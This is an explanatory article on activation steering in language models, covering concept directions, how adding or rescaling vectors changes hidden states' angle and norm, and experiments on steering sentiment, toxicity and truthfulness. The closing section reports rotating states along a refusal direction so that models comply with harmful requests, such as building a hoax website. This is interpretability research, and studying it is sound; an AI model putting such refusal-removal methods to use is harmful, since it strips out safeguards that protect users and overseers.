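# Does Activation Steering Add a New Concept Direction or Rescale an Existing One?

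## What activation steering changes, and three senses of "new direction"

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, and prompting changes the text it receives; steering changes neither. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method in three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector that captures the concept's direction inside the model, and add that vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text. Researchers have used this method to alter things such as tone, factuality and safety-related behaviour.

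A change in the output doesn't show what kind of direction the added vector lies along. It might be one the model already uses for the concept, in which case steering increases or decreases an existing quantity. Or it might be one that plays no part in ordinary processing but happens to have the intended effect in later layers.

### Hidden states and concept directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

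The hidden states discussed here come from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking linear combinations of its entries (after a normalisation step, which the paper sets aside) and "writes" by adding its own result back in. An experimenter who adds a vector from outside is therefore performing the same kind of operation as the layers. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at one layer can affect many later ones.

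Individual entries of a hidden state are no more special than other directions in the space, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that act on it to match, and get the same model. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single entries, guided by the linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts such as sentiment or grammatical number correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes at least three readings of the hypothesis in use. On the subspace reading, pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", all differ along the same line. On the measurement reading, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as input) can recover the concept. On the intervention reading, adding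 a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

These readings are easy to confuse because the objects involved look alike. In GPT-2 small, a sentiment probe and a steering vector are both lists of 768 numbers. But the probe measures activations, while the steering vector displaces them. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show that the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, and conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims.

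The linear representation hypothesis also doesn't have to hold for every feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. Days of the week are a known problem for the strong version, since some models arrange them in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A question about one steering vector needs only the weak version, for the concept being steered. Lee and colleagues add that such a claim is well defined only once the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset are specified. "The sentiment direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction at a particular place in a particular model, defined using a particular dataset.

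### A film review and two edits

Sentiment will serve as a running example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the slots with two positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or two negative ones (horrible, hated) and recorded the hidden state at the adjective. Subtracting the mean hidden state for the negative reviews from the mean for the positive reviews gives a vector that points from negative to positive sentiment. Taking this difference in means is the most common way to get a steering vector.

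The steering vector depends on which sets of examples are compared. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that a label such as "positive sentiment" doesn't specify the comparison. Positive minus negative and positive minus neutral can give different vectors, and both could have that label. A difference in means will also pick up anything else that separates the two sets of examples. If the positive reviews in a sample happen to be longer, part of the vector will reflect length.

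Additive steering replaces the hidden state x with x + αs, where s is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues gave a model a review that opened "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it" and stopped before its verdict. As the model completed the review, they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction, aiming to turn the completion from praise to complaint without changing the prompt.

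The other basic edit, directional ablation, removes a direction instead of pushing along it. It replaces x by x − (x·s)s, where the dot product x·s is the distance that x extends along s. Afterwards that distance is zero and everything at right angles to s is as it was. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the two edits side by side for refusal, adding a direction to induce refusals and projecting it out to suppress them. (Rotation is a third option, which *Selective Steering* (2026) lists next to these two.)

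Adding s depends on the vector's length, whereas projecting it out depends only on the line it lies on. Yao and colleagues give the example of an earlier study by Arditi and colleagues, who added a refusal vector at its original length, projected out the line through it, and counted both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both edits are legitimate, but they test slightly different things.

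As an invented example, suppose the warm review's hidden state extends 2 units along s. Steering with α = −5 takes it to −3, ablation takes it to 0, and steering with α = 2 takes it to 4. That last edit both adds 2 units along s and doubles the amount already there. Whenever a state has a non-zero amount along s, adding more of s also multiplies that amount by some factor.

The scaling factor also depends on the reference point. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) writes a hidden state as a fixed bias, the same for every input, plus a sum of concept directions with their own coefficients, and it measures a concept from the bias rather than from zero. If the bias contributes 1 unit along s, the warm review's own share is 1, and steering from 2 to 4 triples that share to 3. Ablation sets the total to 0, so the review's share becomes −1, which is mildly negative rather than neutral. *Refusal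 in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) similarly cautions that a projected state is not guaranteed to land anywhere meaningful. "Rescaling" therefore means multiplying the part of a state that lies along a direction, measured from a stated reference point.

So whether steering adds a direction or rescales an existing one depends on facts about the model, not just the formula for the edit. Which facts matter depends on what "new" means.

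### Three senses of "new"

In the geometric sense, a direction is new if the edited hidden state points somewhere the original did not. Steering nearly always does this, because adding s to x turns x unless x already lies along s. It usually changes the norm (length) of x as well. But swapping "enjoyed" for "hated" in the prompt also turns the hidden state, and nobody would say that the swap gave the model a new concept. The size of the turn also depends on the inner product used to measure the angle, and the linear representation hypothesis does not specify one.

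The word "polar" has two meanings in work on steering. One comes from polar coordinates, which describe a vector by its length and angle. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split hidden states this way, into a norm and an angular concept score, the cosine of the angle between the state and the steering direction. The other meaning refers to the two poles of an axis, such as positive and negative sentiment. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) calls its fitted concept subspaces "bipolar", meaning that the training sentences came from both poles. A change in one sense need not be a change in the other, since a state can turn towards the positive pole while remaining on the negative side, or grow longer without turning. Here, "polar shift" is a working term, not an established one, for a change in a state's angle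 to a concept axis, in its norm, or in the pole it lies towards. Such a shift is a difference between the state before and after steering, so it does not show how the model uses the axis without steering.

In the statistical sense, a direction is new if the positions of natural activations along it do not already vary with the concept. Natural activations are the hidden states that ordinary text produces without intervention. To check the film-review vector, one would run the model on many reviews, compute x·s for each, and see whether the values vary with sentiment. The reviews should not be ones used to compute the vector, because if s is a difference in means, the averages of the two groups used to compute it differ along s by construction, and a gap between them is not evidence of such variation.

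Natural activations can also vary along a direction without reaching every point on it. If the activations for natural reviews range from −4 to 4 along a direction, then −3 is an ordinary value and −300 is not. Grant, Han and colleagues point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that researchers who edit activations generally assume the edited states are realistic for the model, but often don't test this assumption.

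In the causal sense, a direction is new if later layers do not read it in natural runs. A direction can track sentiment perfectly and still have no influence on the next word. Grant and colleagues use the term "behavioural null-space" for changes that can be added to any state in a given set without changing the output. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and conclude that later layers read s in natural runs because a push along s changes the output. That result shows only that they respond to s under steering. The differences along s that arise naturally, such as between a kind review and a harsh one, may not contribute to the model's ordinary output.

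### Used, dormant, disconnected and inert directions

The statistical and causal senses are independent, so together they give four kinds of direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) names two of these kinds and illustrates them with a small network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. These three hidden units are examples of three of the kinds. An example of the fourth would be a hidden unit, not in their network, with a constant value of 0 and an output weight of 0.

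| | Moving along it can change the output | Moving along it never changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural activations vary along it with the concept** | **Used.** Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output. | **Disconnected.** Unit 1 copies the input, but its output weight is 0. |
| **Natural activations do not vary along it with the concept** | **Dormant.** Unit 2 is always 0, but any other value would reach the output, doubled. | **Inert.** Unit 4 is always 0 and its output weight is 0. |

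In the film-review case, a used direction would be one along which good and bad reviews differ and from which later layers work out whether "great" or "terrible" should come next. A disconnected direction would record the same difference with nothing downstream picking it up. Along a dormant direction, kind and harsh reviews would look alike, yet a push would still make "terrible" more likely. (Makelov and colleagues' formal definition of "causally disconnected" requires only the lack of effect, so it covers the inert cell too. The table splits the two because a disconnected direction carries information about the concept and an inert one does not.)

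A steering vector changes behaviour by definition, so it cannot be purely disconnected or purely inert. The question of adding versus rescaling can therefore be tested by checking whether the vector is used or dormant. Steering with a used vector changes the amount of something the model already represents, whereas steering with a dormant one introduces a quantity absent from natural runs, even if the resulting text looks familiar.

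Real vectors will fit the table less neatly than toy units do. A direction that is constant across film reviews may vary across news reports, so "dormant" always means dormant on some body of text. Natural activations might vary only slightly along a direction, while a visible effect on the output requires a push many times larger. The table has no good cell for that case. One vector can also have parts in several cells. Makelov and colleagues are mainly concerned with a blend of a disconnected part and a dormant part, which can be mistaken for a used direction under a common test.

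### Why the answer matters

A dormant direction may be enough for someone who only wants gentler film reviews, but it becomes a problem when people treat successful steering as evidence about the model. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, say one advantage of such methods is that steering a representation and watching the output can verify that the representation causes the expected change. On their view, a successful check should increase researchers' confidence that they have identified the concept's representation correctly. The check may justify some more confidence, but it only places the vector in the left-hand column of the table, and a dormant direction passes it as well as a used one does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) says the problem with effects that run through dormant directions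 is that the network does not produce them itself.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. Two runs can reach the same answer by different computations, so they distinguish three properties of an edit: whether it changes behaviour, whether the change depends on that particular direction, and whether later computation uses the edited value as it would use a state the model produced itself. An edit can have the first two properties without the third.

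The difference matters when someone uses the sentiment vector s to monitor the model without steering it, taking x·s as a measure of how the model is judging a review. If the direction is used, x·s tracks something that affects the verdict, but if it is dormant, x·s would barely change from one review to the next, even though the same vector steers well. Claims that the model represents sentiment along s, or uses s to decide its verdict, are also about runs without steering. Successful steering therefore supports treating the vector as part of the model's own computation only if it moves the state along a used direction.

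## The geometry of adding a vector: angle, norm and sign

Additive steering rotates a hidden state and changes its length by amounts that depend on both the state and the strength α.

### Norm and angle after a push

Write r for the norm of the hidden state x, and c for its angular concept score, the cosine of the angle between x and the steering direction s. The state then extends a distance rc along s. The rest of it lies at right angles to s and, by Pythagoras, has length r√(1 − c²). Adding αs changes the distance along s from rc to rc + α and leaves the rest alone, so the new norm is

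√((rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²)) = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

and the new score is the new distance along s divided by the new norm:

(rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²).

Suppose a film review produces a state with r = 10 and c = 0.1. The state extends 1 unit along the sentiment direction and about 9.95 units at right angles to it. Steering with α = 5 raises the norm to √135 (about 11.6) and the score to 6/11.6 (about 0.52). The angle between the state and the sentiment direction falls from about 84 degrees to about 59. Other strengths give the following results.

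| α | Distance along s | Norm | Score | Angle to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 10.7 | −0.37 | 112° |
| −1 (same as ablation here) | 0 | 9.95 | 0 | 90° |
| 0 (no steering) | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 84° |
| 5 | 6 | 11.6 | 0.52 | 59° |
| 10 | 11 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 42° |
| 50 | 51 | 52.0 | 0.98 | 11° |

The first 5 units turn the state by 25 degrees, and the next 5 turn it by only 17. At high strengths, adding more of the vector mostly increases the state's norm. Adding the vector can also shorten a state, but only if it opposes the state's existing component along s. For this state, any α between −2 and 0 reduces the norm, which is smallest at α = −1, where the component along s is zero.

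The same α turns a longer state much less. With r = 100, c = 0.1 and α = 5, the state turns by less than 3 degrees. Such differences in norm are common within a single prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Llama and Qwen models the first token can have a far larger norm than the others. They also compared the norms of the last tokens of different prompts, three-quarters of the way through the network. The standard deviation was about 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. Norms also tend to grow from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen point out in *Angular Steering* (2025) that this is why additive steering needs such careful tuning of α.

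One can instead choose a target score γ and solve for the strength that reaches it. Aparin and Gaintseva give the answer as

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

For the film-review state, reaching a score of 0.5 requires a strength of α = 4.7, and reaching 0.9 requires α = 19.5. The required strength is proportional to the state's length, r.

Another variant adds αs and then scales the result back to the original state's norm. In the example, this multiplies the steered state by 10/11.6, or 0.86. The angle stays at 59 degrees, but the distance along s drops from 6 to 5.2, and the part at right angles to s drops from 9.95 to 8.6. Preserving the norm therefore also shrinks whatever else the state encodes in that part, such as the review's topic or grammar.

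### Adding to a component or multiplying it

Rescaling the component along s by a factor k replaces x with x + (k − 1)(x·s)s. This still adds a multiple of s, but the multiple depends on the state's existing component along s.

If a hidden state has a component of +1 along the steering vector, adding 5 to that component and multiplying it by 6 both give 6. The rest of the network produces the same output in either case, because the output of a standard transformer is a function of the hidden states at any one layer, however those states were produced (*The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, 2026).

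If a state's component along s is −1, adding 5 changes it to +4, while multiplying by 6 changes it to −6. If s runs from negative to positive sentiment and the state represents a harsh review, addition makes the sentiment positive and multiplication makes it more negative. Multiplying by a positive factor never changes the component's sign. A negative factor does, but it also turns praise into complaint. If the component is zero, multiplication leaves it at zero, while addition shifts it by the same amount as in any other state.

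Adding and rescaling can be told apart only by comparing several states. Suppose two reviews sit at +1 and −1 on the sentiment axis, 2 units apart. Adding 5 moves them to 6 and 4, still 2 units apart, while multiplying by 6 moves them to 6 and −6, which are 12 units apart. Addition shifts all the states equally along the axis, whereas multiplication by more than 1 stretches the distances between them. Both operations move the first review to 6, so its increase in sentiment doesn't show which one was used.

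Multiplying the component along s also differs from multiplying a whole activation vector. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) learn one number for each chosen place in the network and multiply the entire vector there by it. They describe this as strengthening, weakening or reversing directions the model already encodes, in contrast to adding a vector, which changes direction as well as magnitude.

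That description holds for the vector being scaled, but not always for the residual stream. Some of the scaled vectors are the outputs of single layers, before the model adds them to the stream. Doubling such an output changes only its magnitude, but it also adds a second copy of the output to the stream, which usually changes the stream's direction.

### Where zero is

These components are all measured from zero, but a component of zero need not mean "no sentiment". *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* explains that this is because most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree, and because typical activations are often far from the origin. It proposes choosing a reference state x₀ and measuring the amount of a concept as (x − x₀)·s. The multiplying edit then becomes x + (k − 1)((x − x₀)·s)s, and removing the concept means setting the state's component along s to that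 of x₀ rather than to 0.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) show in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* that averaged hidden states can consist largely of an offset from zero shared by all the texts. They averaged the hidden states that GPT-2 XL produced on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then listed the words whose vectors had the largest dot products with each average. The top five words were the same for all three genres and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean over a sample of general training text, the top words for the fantasy vector included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and those for the sports vector included "victorious" and "triumph".

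A hypothetical example shows how the choice of zero point affects the way we describe steering. Suppose kind reviews average 5 along s, harsh reviews average −1, and the sample contains three harsh reviews for every kind one. The overall mean is then 0.5, and the midpoint between the two class averages is 2. Steering adds 5 to a review at 1, which moves it to 6.

| Reference point | Amount before | Amount after | Description of the push |
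|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 6 | Sixfold rescaling |
| Overall mean (0.5) | 0.5 | 5.5 | Elevenfold rescaling |
| Midpoint between classes (2) | −1 | 4 | Crossing to the other pole |

All three rows have the same hidden state before the vector is added and the same hidden state after. In the first two, adding the vector counts as increasing what was already there, but in the third it counts as a reversal, which no positive rescaling could produce.

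The midpoint is the natural zero for telling which pole a state is closer to, and unlike the overall mean, it doesn't move when the mix of reviews changes. For a concept without an opposite, such as whether a text mentions football, the average of the examples without the concept is a better zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* uses that average and sets the scale so that the average of the examples with the behaviour is 1.

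Measuring from the overall mean also keeps us from describing a push along s as rescaling when natural states don't vary along s. If they all sit at the same point, each has an amount of 0 measured from the mean, and multiplying by any factor leaves it there. Measured from zero, the same states might all have an amount of 3, and someone could describe a push to 6 as doubling a quantity that carried no information. A claim that steering rescales something therefore needs natural variation around the reference point.

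### Addition and ablation as rotations

If one ignores length, adding and ablating are both ways of turning the hidden state. Vu and Nguyen derive this by splitting the state, as above, into a part along s and a part at right angles to it. Call the direction of the second part u. Every state that one can reach by adding or removing s lies in the plane that contains s and u, which is also the plane of s and x. A direction in that plane is fully described by its angle to s, so after scaling to length 1 the original state is

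cos(θ₀)s + sin(θ₀)u,

where tan(θ₀) is the length of the right-angled part divided by the distance along s. Addition leaves the numerator of that fraction alone and adds α to the denominator. The result, again at length 1, has the same form with a new angle θ₁, so the edit has rotated the state by θ₁ − θ₀. Ablation leaves only the part along u, which is at 90 degrees to s, so it is a rotation by 90° − θ₀. In the running example, steering with α = 5 rotates the state 25 degrees towards s and ablation rotates it 6 degrees away.

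However large α becomes, addition only brings the angle between the state and s closer to 0 degrees, or to 180 degrees if α is negative. It can't rotate the state past s, because that would require reversing the component along u, which addition doesn't change. Vu and Nguyen use this limit to argue for rotating states directly. Their method uses the same plane for all states and can rotate a state's projection onto that plane by any angle.

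The equivalence with rotation is exact only when the norm is fixed. In a running model, norms stay roughly constant at best, so Vu and Nguyen call addition and ablation approximate rotations. The equivalence also applies to only one state at a time. Each hidden state rotates by its own angle in the plane it spans with s, so adding s to every state is not a single rotation of the whole space.

### What normalisation cancels, and what it leaves

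Length can be ignored because each layer reads only a normalised copy of the hidden state in the residual stream. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 use RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a fixed learned number. Doubling a state doubles its root mean square, so the division cancels the change, and RMSNorm(kx) = RMSNorm(x) for any positive k. LayerNorm, the older version that GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the entries and has the same property.

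Rescaling the whole state by a positive factor therefore doesn't affect the next read, but rescaling only the component along s does, because it changes the state's direction. In the example, multiplying that component by 6 gives the same 59-degree state as adding 5. Normalisation then removes the extra length and keeps the new angle.

Because the normalised copy has a fixed overall size, increasing the share of s also shrinks everything else. The part at right angles to s reaches the next layer about 14% smaller than it would have been without steering when α = 5, and about 81% smaller when α = 50. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) analyses the same mechanism in video generators, where a few entries of the hidden state are naturally enormous. One very large entry increases the number that normalisation divides by, which shrinks the contribution of all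 the others.

In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of crowding-out in a text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. They trained a classifier to predict a token's position in the prompt from the normalised sum of its word vector and its position vector, and on ordinary inputs it was right every time. They then multiplied only the word vector, by up to 16. Accuracy fell quickly once the word vector was longer than usual for the encoder.

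A state's norm still matters because the model normalises only the copy that a layer reads. The layer adds its output to the full-length state in the stream, so the longer the state is, the less each later layer changes its direction. Suppose a layer's output has length 5 and is at right angles to a state of length 10. Adding the output turns the state by about 27 degrees. If the state were twice as long, the layer would read the same normalised copy and produce the same output, but adding it would turn the state by only about 14 degrees.

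Kim and colleagues prove a general bound: if all the remaining layers together can add at most a length S, and the state's norm r is greater than S, the state turns by at most (π/2)·S/(r − S) radians over the rest of the network. This bound goes to zero as r grows, so the direction of a state with a very large norm barely changes.

They observed the effect with made-up words that stand for a particular object, such as someone's dog. The usual way of learning vectors for these words often gives them norms above 20, while ordinary words in the encoder have norms of about 0.4. States for these words turned by an average of 21 degrees per layer, compared with 34 degrees for words they had trained at an ordinary norm. The two sets of words also differ in direction, so norm may not explain the whole gap. The fiftyfold increase in norm is also far larger than the 16% increase in the running example.

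In a language model, two steered states with the same angle and different norms give the next layer the same normalised input, but they begin to diverge when that layer's output is added. If the output has length 5 and is at right angles to the state, it turns the steered state of length 11.6 by 23 degrees and the version shrunk back to length 10 by 27 degrees. Plain addition is therefore slightly harder for later layers to reverse than the norm-preserving version. The difference in norm has no effect just before the final normalisation, because no layers remain to add anything to the state.

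### When an angle is well defined

In a network without normalisation, the angle by which an edit turns the state means little, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix M, we could store Mx in the residual stream in place of x, adjust what each layer writes to match, and undo M in the weights with which each layer reads. Every output would stay the same, but an M that stretched one axis tenfold would change nearly every angle. The same edit might then turn the state by 60 degrees instead of 25, and the network's behaviour would give us no reason to prefer either figure.

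In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, argued that normalisation removes this freedom. For the rewriting to work with RMSNorm, some fixed matrix T must turn the normalised old state into the normalised new one. (The learned multipliers can go into the weights of the layer that reads next.) So for every x,

Mx/‖Mx‖ = T(x/‖x‖).

Rearranging gives M⁻¹Tx = (‖x‖/‖Mx‖)x. The matrix M⁻¹T therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself, which a matrix can do only if the multiple is the same for all vectors. So ‖x‖/‖Mx‖ is constant, and M scales all lengths by the same factor. This means M is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling, so it preserves every angle.

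With LayerNorm, M may also shift states along the vector whose entries are all 1, since LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries. Angles are then well defined once we subtract from each vector the average of its own entries. For GPT-2 small, it is safer to do this subtraction before computing an angular concept score.

Murphy and Brostow considered the angles between vectors that measure how strongly a push at one layer promotes each word. These vectors behave like probes, and Yao and colleagues pointed out that probes and steering vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates. If the only changes allowed are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, the two transform the same way up to an overall factor. The argument therefore also covers the angle between a hidden state and a steering vector.

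This partly answers the complaint that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify an inner product, since a network with RMSNorm does specify one, up to scale. However, the result applies to one model at a time, and it defines the angle between two directions without explaining what that angle means. The angle can be a well-defined 40 degrees even if the two directions have nothing in common that anyone could name.

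### Why a rotation does not identify a new direction

Murphy and Brostow also note that, because of normalisation, a push tilts the direction that later layers receive rather than rescaling its length. The state is a sum of many components, so turning up any one of them, including one that the model relies on all the time, tilts the sum. The tilt therefore doesn't show that steering adds a new direction.

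The size of the tilt is no better as evidence. A random direction in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically lies within 2 or 3 degrees of a right angle to any given hidden state. With r = 10, c = 0 and α = 5, adding a vector in that direction reduces its angle to the state from 90 degrees to about 63. This meaningless vector turns the state by 27 degrees, slightly more than the 25 degrees for the sentiment direction in the running example, because the state had a smaller component along it to begin with.

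Behaviour may well differ between the two, but comparing them takes care. Vu and Nguyen rotated states within a random plane and saw little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. However, a random plane in thousands of dimensions contains so little of a typical state that rotating that part hardly changes the state.

The formulas for norm and angle depend only on r, c and α, which can have the same values for a used direction and a dormant one. Suppose steering raises the component along s from 1 to 6. The norm rises to 11.6 and the angle falls to 59 degrees, whether s is used or dormant. If s is used, 6 might be a normal value for enthusiastic reviews, and later layers would respond as they do to enthusiasm. If s is dormant, every review might have a value near 1, and only the steered state would reach 6.

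## Experiments that separate angle, norm and scaling

Adding a vector changes both a hidden state's angle to the steering direction and its norm, so an ordinary steering experiment can't show which change altered the model's behaviour. Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering rules that change one while holding the other fixed. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

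For each model and dataset, they computed a steering direction as a difference in means from 256 pairs of positive and negative completions. They then edited hidden states at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the network. Two of the four datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, contain positive and negative film reviews. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common false answers.

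### Concept information in direction and norm

Aparin and Gaintseva first checked whether information about each concept is in a hidden state's direction or its norm. They trained linear probes to tell positive examples from negative ones, using the raw state, the state scaled to length 1, or the norm alone. On SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three probes were right 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% of the time. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the states to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes that used only the norm had accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

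Scaling the states could hardly have made a difference in the Llama and Qwen models, because their last-token norms vary so little. Gemma-2-9B-it is a better test because its norms vary much more. Raw and scaled states gave similar accuracy there too, although the probes were less accurate overall, at 58% for truthfulness and 75% for IMDB reviews.

The probes' success shows that, for these concepts, the norm adds almost nothing that a linear probe can use. But the probes could use any direction in the hidden state, so the concept may not vary along the steering vector.

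### Holding the angle fixed

The main experiment compared six steering rules. A rule can push every token with the same strength, which lets the angular concept score vary between tokens, or it can adjust the push for each token so that they all reach the same target score.

| Rule | What it does to each hidden state | Keeps the norm? | Same score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Adds the same αs | No | No |
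| Renormalised addition | Adds the same αs, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds whatever multiple of s reaches the target score | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | Rotates the state to the target score | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | Rotates the state by the same angle towards s | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical steering | Rotates the state to the target score, then multiplies its norm by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

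Matched addition and spherical steering produce states with the same direction but different norms. The film-review state starts with norm 10 and score 0.1. Raising its score to 0.7 by matched addition increases the norm to 13.9, while spherical steering leaves it at 10.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured steering's effect on the concept with a task score, such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. They measured side effects with 300 general-knowledge questions and with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They computed perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's.

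Matched addition and spherical steering gave similar results at low target scores. At high target scores, spherical steering caused much higher perplexity and usually lower accuracy on the general-knowledge questions. The two methods' effects on the concept remained comparable on average but varied more between models and datasets.

Scaled spherical steering tests the effect of the norm more directly because β changes only the edited state's norm. The table shows average results (task gains in percentage points) without scaling and with a 20% increase in norm.

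| Target score | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across the β values Aparin and Gaintseva tried, from 0.9 to 1.2, the task gain at each target score varied by no more than about 2.5 points. They conclude that the angle controls the intended effect and the norm controls stability.

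The results at scores of 0.3 and 0.5 support this well, since task gains there varied by less than 1 point. The results at 0.7 support it less well, because the gain roughly doubled, from 2.3 points at β = 0.9 to 4.8 at β = 1.2. However, steering to 0.7 is impractical because even with the larger norm, perplexity was more than 80 times its normal value and the task gain was lower than at 0.3.

Perplexity on Wikipedia passages also depends on more than fluency. A model steered to be more positive should predict neutral encyclopaedia text slightly worse, even if its own writing is fluent. That might explain a small rise in perplexity, but not an eightyfold one.

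### When restoring the norm makes little difference

Renormalised addition and fixed addition give the same direction and differ only in norm, as do spherical steering and matched addition. But the difference in norm hardly mattered between renormalised and fixed addition. Aparin and Gaintseva found that these two fixed-strength rules had similar task scores and perplexity at all the strengths they tested.

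Fixed rotation had much higher perplexity than renormalised addition at high average scores. Both rules keep the norm, so that can't explain the difference. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute it to how each rule distributes its effect over tokens. Adding a fixed vector turns long states less than short ones, while fixed rotation turns every state by the same angle, stopping early only if the state reaches s.

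The first token may be part of the reason. Attention heads in many models place a large share of their attention on it. Its state has an unusually large norm in Llama and Qwen models, so fixed addition barely turns it. Fixed rotation turns it as much as any other token's state, and spherical steering forces it to the target score, which could disrupt everything that attends to it. Leaving the first token unedited would be a simple test of this.

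So the norm has a large effect on fluency when every token must reach a high score, but a small effect under the ordinary method of adding the same vector everywhere.

### Why a larger norm might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state's norm partly determines how much information it can hold. If a state must point strongly towards s while its norm stays the same, it can hold less information about the topic, grammar and other context. A larger norm would let it hold more.

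That explanation is incomplete because the next layer receives a normalised copy of the state, so multiplying the whole state by 1.2 doesn't change that layer's input. Any benefit must come from later layers adding their outputs to the unnormalised state.

Later layers receive an unusual state and may produce unusual outputs. The extra length may limit the harm from these outputs, because they change the direction of a longer state less.

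Another possibility is that the larger norm restores the context, the part of the state at right angles to s, to its usual length. Rotating a state that starts nearly at right angles to s to a score of 0.7 shrinks the context to about 71% of its original length. Multiplying the result by 1.4 restores the context to full length, and matched addition keeps it there automatically. Later layers learned to add their outputs to context of roughly that length.

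If the benefit comes from restoring the context, the best β should be about 1.00, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.40 for target scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If it comes from limiting later outputs, perplexity could keep falling above those values. The best β did rise with the target score, but Aparin and Gaintseva tested nothing above 1.2, so their results fit both explanations.

The experiments also used only one steering depth and always took a difference in means as the direction. The balance between angle and norm could differ at other layers, for other ways of finding a direction, or for behaviours more complex than sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness.

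### Rotating refusal on and off

Vu and Nguyen tested rotation on refusal in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed the refusal direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. The plane of rotation contains this direction and the direction along which the refusal vectors from different layers vary most. They rotated states to angles 10 degrees apart around the full circle and recorded the models' answers to 104 other harmful requests.

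All the models refused most often along one arc of the circle and complied most often along the opposite arc, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B-it. In one example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create a hoax website. The model refused at 20 degrees, gave a hesitant partial answer at 100, complied at 200, and at 300 offered information about misinformation instead.

Rotating every state often made the two smallest models incoherent, even though the rotation preserved the norm. For instance, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered English prompts with refusal phrases in various languages. Vu and Nguyen got more fluent text by rotating only the states that already had a positive component along the refusal direction. With this restriction, accuracy on general benchmarks stayed close to normal at most angles, except in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

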